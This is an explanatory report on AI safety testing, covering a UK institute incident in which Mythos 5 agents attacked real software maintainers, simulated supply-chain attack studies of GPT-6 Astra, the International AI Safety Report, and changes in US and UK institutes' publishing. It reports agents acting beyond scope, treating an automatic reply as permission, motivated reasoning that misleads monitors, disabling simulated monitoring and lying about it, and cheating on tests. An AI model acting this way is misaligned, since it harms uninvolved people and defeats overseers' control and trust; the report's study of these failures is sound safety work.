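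Anthropic then searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that such behaviour is rare across a developer's testing and training overall. It gives little idea of the rate under the conditions that matter most, a hard hacking task combined with an open connection, because few of those transcripts would have involved both.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges

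The institute then built a simulated version of the situation and used it to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios written by a language model. In each, Astra had to solve a hacking challenge on specified networks, with internet access that appeared incidental. A second language model simulated the computers, websites and people, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

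Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, like those an agent writes when the record of a task becomes too long for it to process at once. The summaries described repeated failures, which in one published example had gone on for more than 19 hours. None of the suggested next steps mentioned a supply-chain attack.

GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios. Even if the five runs of each scenario are counted as one, the 23-point gap between the two newer models would be more than four times its standard error. Some runs ended while a model was stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

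Clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had most often misbehaved in early testing, it reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs. When the testers added a sentence to the task saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Operators can therefore prevent much of this behaviour by adding such a sentence, but they can't rely on it alone.

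In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the older models never asked. The scaffold always sent the same automatic reply telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. GPT-6 Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The reply is standard in the institute's software, and it is ambiguous enough to have made the problem worse. An operator could replace it with one that refuses permission by default.

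The main reason to doubt the result is that GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified an attack by pointing out that its surroundings were artificial, and it was occasionally right about flaws in the simulation. Some of the increase over GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore come from GPT-6 Astra being more likely to dismiss the scenario as fake.

Souly and colleagues gave several reasons to remain concerned. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also made false claims about flaws, such as counting 63 characters in a 64-character string, so its talk of simulation may have been an excuse. And it broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real. This last point is correct, but it shows only that the model would disobey, which is less serious than being willing to harm real people.

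The testers had also switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The rates therefore overstate the risk from the product OpenAI sells, which has those filters on.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked real people

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an October simulation that replayed the incident to test whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character. If it had, better information should have stopped the model.

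The researchers summarized the record of the run up to the point where the agent was about to submit its code. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays, Mythos 5 continued the task for up to 50 turns. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications in place, it still continued the attack in every run, so the facts about who would be harmed had no visible effect on what it did. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

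"Continuing" included preparing an attack as well as attempting one, so some of these runs were less serious than others. The replays began after the agent had settled on its plan, so they show how hard it was to get Mythos 5 to abandon such a plan, but not how readily it would choose one.

Five other models often continued in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. These were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. How many models showed this mismatch between words and actions depends on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the clear mismatches were in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

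Mythos 5 often defended its actions with bad arguments. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026. It also argued in a circle that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a responsible exercise would never let it attack a stranger.

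Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were ordinary errors, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers concluded that the model was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", interpreting the evidence to support the conclusion that let it continue the task.

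The attacks continued in the replays even after the researchers replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones. The agent had called real people "personas" in its summary of its work, so a guess made early in the original run could have become an accepted fact later. This could be a simpler explanation for part of the original behaviour.

The institute suspects that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that made finishing seem acceptable. Its evidence is indirect, because it didn't have detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

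Such reasoning can also mislead the people and software that monitor agents. Anthropic found that, in one of its own incidents, its monitoring of past transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made the attack seem legitimate.

### What the simulations show about real use

For the October study, the institute also ran eight models through the 100 simulated scenarios:

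| Model | Runs | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
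| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring, since a model that holds back mainly because an attack looks difficult might go ahead if it became more skilled or the target were easier. Opus 4.8's rate is probably an underestimate, because the model reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

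The 60% for Mythos 5 comes from scenarios the institute designed to bring out this behaviour, so it does not estimate how often the model would attack someone in ordinary use. Even in the real test, with the filters off and an open connection, only one of the model's 43 runs produced the full supply-chain attempt. The simulations are more useful for comparing models under the same pressure.

Even the comparison between models is uncertain, because they differed in how often they noticed the test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether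 the low rates for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 meant that Anthropic had improved its models' conduct or that the models had become better at recognising such tests.

Opus 5 was one of the models tested, but it also simulated the environment and classified the results. This could have favoured or penalised some models, but small grading errors couldn't explain the wide gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

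The incident shows that models' attacks aren't confined to simulations where nobody can be hurt. Mythos 5 stated that its targets were simulated, but they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI also found models stating that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work. They recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model states that its surroundings are simulated. This advice is sound, but it doesn't settle how much to discount the misconduct rate for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which made such statements in most runs.

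One incident can't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. UK AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and the versions it tested were not on sale. The test conditions are more common inside AI companies and other organisations with special access, where capable agents may work for long periods with fewer filters.

### Changes to the institute's tests

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also shared transcripts with METR for an independent review and began checking past tests for similar behaviour.

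UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reports that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Internet access, previously standard in cyber tests, now needs a specific justification. The institute had also promised more checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and the institute resumed most of its testing that week.

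## The capability conclusions of the International AI Safety Report

The UK and US institutes mostly report on particular models, while the International AI Safety Report reviews research from many sources to judge what general-purpose AI can do and how dangerous it is. It includes few original tests and treats the institutes' results as one of several kinds of evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the project.

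The governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed in November 2023 to support the report. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. Two short "key updates" came out in October and November 2025, the first on capabilities and the second on how developers and governments manage risk. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's briefing of the same name.

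### Who writes it and who reviews it

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read a full draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. The UK institute ran the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. No edition recommends specific policies.

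The panel gives the report much of its standing, but its members provide only technical feedback. A disclaimer says the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor or of the governments that supported it. It would therefore be wrong to cite a conclusion as the agreed position of the panel members' countries. The 2025 panel had members from 30 countries, including an official from the US Commerce Department. The 2026 edition lists 29 of the same countries and omits the United States, but the list may be incomplete because it is introduced with "including".

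Bengio kept AI companies' representatives out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 draft, which assesses their models. The report marks references that come from AI companies with an asterisk, and its passages on biological weapons rely heavily on these references.

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
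|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No clear current threat from biology; chemical weapons not assessed | Some ability to give instructions and solve problems for known weapons | Expert level or better on many relevant tests; effect on real risk uncertain |
| Cyber attacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Can do tasks of low and medium complexity | Criminals and states actively use AI; no fully autonomous attack reported |
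| Autonomy | Agents very limited | Agents still unreliable on extended tasks | Reliable on some half-hour programming tasks, not on long projects |
| Loss of control | Current systems pose no significant risk | Current systems lack the necessary abilities | Current systems still lack them, but are improving |

### Biological and chemical weapons

The interim conclusion was based on a few studies that compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. Their results were mixed, and no study had tested whether models helped with practical laboratory work. The interim report did not assess chemical weapons because it found too little research.

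By January 2025, a model had sometimes written better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access. One company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". The International AI Safety Report still judged that a real attempt would take substantial further resources and expertise, but noted that a full assessment was difficult because much of the relevant research is classified.

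The 2026 edition had stronger evidence about models' knowledge. On one test of troubleshooting virology procedures, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists. This ranking doesn't show how many questions o3 answered correctly, and human experts can do badly on such tests, as they did on the UK institute's troubleshooting questions.

There was less evidence of practical help. Bengio and colleagues cite one study, from Anthropic's own testing of Claude Opus 4, in which models without safeguards gave people substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on tasks that stood in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Researchers use harmless stand-ins because studying the real steps might break national laws or the treaties that ban such weapons. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they had few participants and used weaker models.

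The International AI Safety Report also covers AI tools built for biology, such as programs that design proteins. One survey rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about 14% of all the best-performing tools. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Researchers have also used a biological AI model to design a heavily modified virus, although that virus infects only bacteria.

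Bengio and colleagues left open how much this raises the real danger. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices, which supports that caution, but it used models from mid-2025 and doesn't settle the question for models from late 2026.

### How "could not rule out" travelled

The clearest change between the two full editions was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models in 2025, such as filters on questions and answers about weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive proof that their models could meaningfully help a novice, but their tests could not rule it out. A Google DeepMind model had triggered an early warning in the company's own risk policy.

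The November 2025 update reported that three leading developers made these decisions because they could not rule out misuse. A box in the 2026 edition gives each company's reasoning and names the models: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, Claude Opus 4, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The edition's list of key developments cites the same decisions to support a broader statement, that scientific advances in AI "have heightened concerns" about biological weapons. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article based on the chair's comments, summarised the edition and stated that the advances had heightened the threat itself.

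Each version is slightly stronger than the last, although the underlying evidence stayed the same. A company can fail to rule out a danger because its model is dangerous or because its tests are too weak to settle the question. The decisions do show that tests that once reassured the companies no longer did. But they are three companies' judgements about their own products, and a minister who reads about them in an international report might easily mistake them for independent findings.

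### Cyber attacks

In May 2024, known models could solve basic hacking exercises or break into a highly insecure website, but they failed at tasks that required many planned steps. By January 2025, researchers had built systems that found and exploited some vulnerabilities by themselves. With human help, one system had discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Hackers working for governments were exploring how AI could help them survey targets.

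The 2026 edition added evidence from real attacks, most of it from AI companies and security firms. In November 2025, one developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. The report considered it "very likely" that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. Thefts of data and passwords had also increased, but the report considered AI's contribution to them limited and secondary to other causes.

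The edition's executive summary misleadingly states that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The detailed section explains that the organisers had planted those vulnerabilities in real programs. The share of flaws an agent finds in an ordinary program can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many the program contains.

The cyber section's summary also places this agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. That doesn't fit the detailed account, in which all the finalists used AI systems, so the ranking may belong to a different competition. Such rankings also depend heavily on the contest. The section reports that one AI system finished in the top 3% of a competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

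Several of the cyber conclusions went out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the February edition that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. They attributed this to basic failures, such as losing track of progress and not recovering from simple errors. By May, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, the UK institute's 32-step cyber range, in most of its attempts. The range has no defenders, but those basic failures no longer stopped the best model.

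The International AI Safety Report also stated that no AI was known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish without human involvement. That changed in July, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies from supposedly secure test environments, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

A third statement in the 2026 edition gave breaking encryption as an example of a task for which AI lacked the necessary numerical precision. On 2 December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #87*). Encryption is no longer a good example of something AI cannot do, although finding a weakness in an encryption method is different from decrypting a particular target's messages.

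### Autonomy

The International AI Safety Report's interim edition described AI agents as a goal that companies were pursuing with very limited success. The 2026 edition measured their progress using METR's data on programming tasks. The best agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of such tasks had been doubling about every seven months. The 2026 edition projected that agents could handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. This agrees with the trend, since seven more doublings would take 49 months, from December 2025 to January 2030, and would turn half an hour into 64 hours, or eight working days.

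The projection now looks slow, at least for hacking. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was reliably solving the UK institute's longest hacking tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more. There were only six such tasks, all with clear goals and ways for the model to check its own work, which most jobs lack. Even so, the results contradict the February judgement that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible", because that judgement covered such tasks in general.

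### Loss of control

The report uses "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Under the 2026 edition's definition, regaining control would have to be extremely costly or impossible, so an AI agent that misbehaves until someone switches it off doesn't qualify.

All three editions conclude that current systems lack the abilities to cause such an outcome, but the evidence behind that conclusion changed. Much of the evidence in the May 2024 edition was theoretical. Some mathematical models suggested that an agent pursuing almost any goal would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help it succeed. The May 2024 edition questioned how far this applied to real systems, partly because most of the models assumed that an agent's goal was random, whereas developers influence what their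 systems pursue.

By January 2025, researchers had tested actual models, and an outside research organisation had found that OpenAI's o1 had the basic abilities for simple "scheming", which here means evading human oversight to achieve a goal. The International AI Safety Report called the overall progress modest.

The 2026 edition describes laboratory experiments in which models switched off simulated monitoring systems and then made false statements about it. The testers had told these models to achieve a goal "at all costs", so the results show what a model can do under an extreme instruction and are poor evidence of what it would do under an ordinary one. Bengio and colleagues therefore separated three conditions for a loss of control. A system would need the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as access to cloud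 computers or permission to spend money.

The International AI Safety Report includes self-replication in its list of abilities and uses the UK institute's tests directly to assess it. A chart shows that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o performed well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at other steps. The report concluded that current models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing identity checks.

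But GPT-4o was a 2024 model, and the institute had since tested better ones. It published those results in the Trends Report, nearly seven weeks before the international report came out but after its cutoff for new evidence. So the international report presented an outdated picture of the institute's findings, although the institute helped run the report's secretariat. The conclusion probably still holds, because the institute also thought that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

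The incidents of July 2026 changed the evidence more. In February, the International AI Safety Report said that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of these behaviours in specific laboratory settings. Then an agent in a UK test attacked a real software project without being told to. The institute stopped the test soon after noticing, so the incident was still far from what the report means by loss of control.

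The International AI Safety Report also warned in February that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them. This conclusion has held up well. Five months later, the UK institute found that every model it checked had attempted to cheat.

### What the cautious wording conveys

In the interim edition, Bengio warned readers that the text would often not offer confident views. The later editions are somewhat firmer about what models can do, but remain vague about how likely the worst outcomes are. For example, the wording on loss of control changed between editions. In May 2024, some experts considered it a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. In January 2025, the matching sentence called it a "modest-likelihood" risk. In 2026, the experts in question viewed it as "sufficiently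 likely" to merit attention.

These sentences give neither a probability nor the number of experts who hold each view, so the change in wording may reflect a shift in opinion or only an editor's preference. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this problem by defining "likely" as a chance of at least 66%. Experts disagree too much about loss of control for a single number to mean much, but the report could have included the range of experts' estimates. The 2026 edition did this for capabilities, adding numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

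The report's best-known phrase, the "evidence dilemma", first appeared in the 2025 edition. It describes the problem that AI can improve suddenly, while evidence about its effects takes time to gather. A government may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful if it acts early, or act too late if it waits for proof. The phrase describes the problem fairly but doesn't help solve it. That would require weighing the damage from a mistaken rule against the harm from acting too late, and the report leaves such choices to policymakers.

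The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, made a similar point in July 2026. The panel wrote in its preliminary report that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel covers a wider range of subjects than the safety report, including human rights and culture. Partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work, the 2026 safety report narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced systems and dropped subjects such as bias and copyright.

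Panel members could ask to have their objections printed in the interim edition, but only Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He thought the report's tone was too negative and feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of discussion of human rights assessments a significant omission.

### Bland and late, or authoritative?

The complaint that the report is bland is partly fair. The 2025 edition called it unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the 2026 edition called it uncertain. Bengio was less guarded when speaking for himself. In the Transformer article about the 2026 edition, he argued that efforts to reduce risk were lagging and pointed to the use of Claude Code in cyber attacks. In September, he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by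 a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). That speech came after the July incidents, which explain part of the difference in tone, but his remarks to Transformer concerned the same evidence as the report.

The cautious wording of the International AI Safety Report also leaves others to draw the overall conclusion. The headline of heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news story, called existing safety practices insufficient, while the report said more mildly that safeguards were improving but had significant limitations.

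The report is worded cautiously so that people with different views can accept it, which makes it hard for readers to dismiss as a company's marketing or a government's propaganda. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that it is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Nominees from China and reviewers from the largest American developers also commented on the draft. CAISI's first report on DeepSeek was easier to dismiss because it came with a cabinet secretary's boast about American dominance. Wide review matters most for claims that one side would like to deny, such as that models now match experts on many tests relevant to biological weapons.

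Wide review doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The misleading 77% figure stayed in the report, probably because reviewers of a 220-page draft check its judgements more carefully than they check whether each summary matches the details.

Lateness is the more serious problem, since a conclusion that was right in December can mislead a minister who reads it in June. The delay comes mainly from publishing once a year, and a consensus report could come out more often. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced that o3 had done far better than any earlier model on several difficult tests, including one of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach. Before the report was published in January, he added a note in his own name saying that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished writing.

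## How the institutes' new missions in 2025 changed what they publish

In 2024 the UK and US institutes tested American models together and published joint reports on them. In 2025 both governments gave their institutes new names and missions. By 2026 all the US institute's reports on particular models were about Chinese ones, while the UK institute wrote mostly about named American models. The new missions explain much of the change in what the US institute published, but little of the change at the UK institute.

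### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that Britain's institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

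In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of the department were already dealing with bias. He had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also kept within the institute's work the possibility that models themselves could cause harm, rather than people misusing them, although the word "security" might seem to exclude it.

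Kyle maintained that the institute's work wouldn't change. His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the new name as a better fit for priorities the team had always had. Ten months later, in *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), called the change a shift to a "more focused remit". The two accounts are compatible if the government mostly ruled out subjects the institute had done little work on. No title on the institute's list of posts mentions bias, before or after the renaming.

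### From safety to competition in the United States

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the American announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. The U.S. Department of Commerce released the final version, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), on 3 June. It had a sharper tone, chose a different new name for the institute, and used the word "safety" only in the old name. In the statement, Lutnick complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation.

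CAISI stayed within NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks, which the Commerce Department called "demonstrable risks". The department didn't list loss of control among its examples. It also gave CAISI new duties to compare American and "adversary" systems, track the adoption of foreign models, look for backdoors and foreign influence in those models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

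In March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI, including promoting the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). None explicitly includes testing American models for dangerous abilities, though the phrase "secure deployment" could cover it.

The June 2025 mandate doesn't require CAISI to publish its evaluations. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) asks it to publish, "as appropriate", only evaluations of Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, according to the full sentence quoted by the law firm Steptoe in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. The plan's passage on national security evaluations, as Steptoe quotes it, asks CAISI to work with security agencies but doesn't ask it to publish. CAISI therefore had a written request to publish on Chinese models but not on American ones.

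### The publication record

The table lists the institutes' main findings on frontier models. It leaves out studies of methods and trends, except for the Trends Report, although some of the omitted studies also include scores for named models.

| Published | Institute | Models | Weights | Main subjects | Form | Tested before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | UK | Five, unnamed | Not stated | Chemistry and biology, hacking, agents, safeguards | Web post | No |
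| Nov 2024 | Both | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | Biology, hacking, software, safeguards | 47-page report | Yes |
| Dec 2024 | Both | o1 | Closed | Biology, hacking, software | Technical report | Yes |
| Sept 2025 | US | Three DeepSeek models | Open | Hacking, software, knowledge, security, censorship, cost | Full report | No |
| Nov 2025 | UK | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Closed | Sabotage of research | Web post | Opus 4.5 at least |
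| Dec 2025 | US | Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship | Short web report | No |
| Dec 2025 | UK | Over 30, unnamed | Both | Most subjects the institute tests | Trends Report | Not stated |
| April 2026 | UK | Mythos Preview | Closed | Hacking | Web post | Yes |
| April 2026 | UK | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and two others | Closed | Sabotage of research | Paper and web post | First two |
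| Spring 2026 | UK | GPT-5.5 | Closed | Hacking, safeguards | Web post | Not stated |
| May 2026 | US | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | Web report | No |
| July 2026 | US | GLM-5.2 | Open | Overall ability, hacking, safeguards, security | 21-page report | No |
| July 2026 | UK | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Hacking | Web post | No |
| July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | Open, but not yet posted | Hacking | Preliminary assessment | No |
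| Sept 2026 | US | GLM-5.3 | Open | Includes hacking | Assessment | No |
| Sept 2026 | UK | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Unsanctioned attacks | Paper and web post | Yes |
| Aug and Oct 2026 | UK | Mythos 5 and others | Closed | Unsanctioned attacks | Incident report, then paper | No |
| By Dec 2026 | UK | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Hacking | Web post | No |

The US institute's reports changed abruptly. Both of its 2024 reports cover closed American models that it tested before release, and every later one covers a Chinese model that had already been released. The UK institute's reports changed more gradually, from broad ones to narrow ones on hacking or model behavior.

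### Why the British reports changed

The new mission shows most clearly in the work on crime. Since the renaming, the UK institute has published posts on AI-generated child abuse images and on how much models could help with fraud. But it also kept working on subjects less obviously related to security, publishing a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants and others on flattery by chatbots and on whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of a £27 million fund for alignment research. Its tests of sabotage and unsanctioned attacks, which bear directly on loss of control, all came out after the renaming.

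The institute's publications on biology suggest that the new mission is not the explanation. Kyle put biological and chemical weapons at the top of the institute's concerns, so the new mission should have led to more public results on them. But the institute has published no comparable update of its biology and chemistry scores since December 2025. In October 2026 it published only two narrower studies, one on removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models and one on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools. Secrecy is a better explanation than a change of interests, because the institute had already withheld its biology findings from both joint reports in 2024.

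Stronger models probably account for much of the rest of the change. In 2024 a report on hacking could only describe which exercises a model solved. By April 2026 a model could complete a simulated attack on a company network, a result that warranted its own publication. Similarly, nobody could have investigated an agent's attack on a real software project before agents could attempt one.

### American closed models since o1

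CAISI does not appear to have published a report devoted to an American closed model since the one on o1. NIST's list of the centre's news through early December 2026 includes none. The list may be incomplete, but a full evaluation of a leading American model would have attracted press coverage.

However, CAISI has published scores for American closed models as points of comparison. In its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a benchmark it had built from 285 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 32% for DeepSeek's model. This is a substantial finding about GPT-5.5, but the report is about DeepSeek's model and lacks the discussion of strengths and failures that o1 received.

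In September 2025, NIST published *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, the nearest thing to a report on an American product. OpenAI published its own account of the collaboration, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the same day. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI said the work had found two new vulnerabilities.

The gap was already 18 months old in June 2026, when officials reportedly ordered CAISI to pause its public reports, so that order cannot explain how the gap began. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, says the pause was to last while the government carried out the president's new executive order. CAISI went on to publish guidance on preparing for incidents and a draft on measuring uplift, as well as its later reports on Chinese models. ABC News's November statement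 that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

Lack of access doesn't explain the gap either, because CAISI had agreements with more American developers than before but published no reports on their models. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements allow tests before and after release (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

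Developers' control over access may still affect what the institutes publish. CAISI can download a Chinese model and publish what it likes, whereas an American company that dislikes a report can decline to provide its next model. That would make Chinese models easier to publish about even without the Action Plan.

Classification became a separate obstacle to publication in 2026. The executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations. In a letter of 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help the whole research community and asked officials to let CAISI publish where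 possible (reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Staffing may have limited how much CAISI could do. Its director left in April 2026 within days of his appointment, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. A small staff with changing leadership could explain short reports or long gaps between them, but not why CAISI spent its time on GLM-5.2 rather than GPT-5.5.

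### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) and Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

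Anthropic's decision to keep its latest Claude model from UK pre-release testing caused concern in the government and the institute, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) found no stated reason from Anthropic for the decision. The company said publicly that only selected American organisations could use the model, because its hacking and biology abilities could be misused, and that it was working to widen access.

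That position doesn't fully explain the decision. Anthropic had also restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations after a US government review, but the UK institute still got to test it. Another possible reason is the July incident, in which Mythos 5 agents attacked real people during a British test. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls. The timing is consistent with a connection, but neither side has confirmed one.

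Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an outside group, METR, tested Mythos 5.1 and reached findings consistent with the company's view that the model posed a low risk in automating AI research. Anthropic published its own figures on the behaviour that had caused the July incident. In its simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

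The UK institute studied the model later, in its October simulations of unsanctioned attacks. It published that work on the same day as Anthropic's study of the July incident, so cooperation had clearly continued. But it had not studied the model in the weeks before release, when the developer could still have changed the product in response to a bad result.

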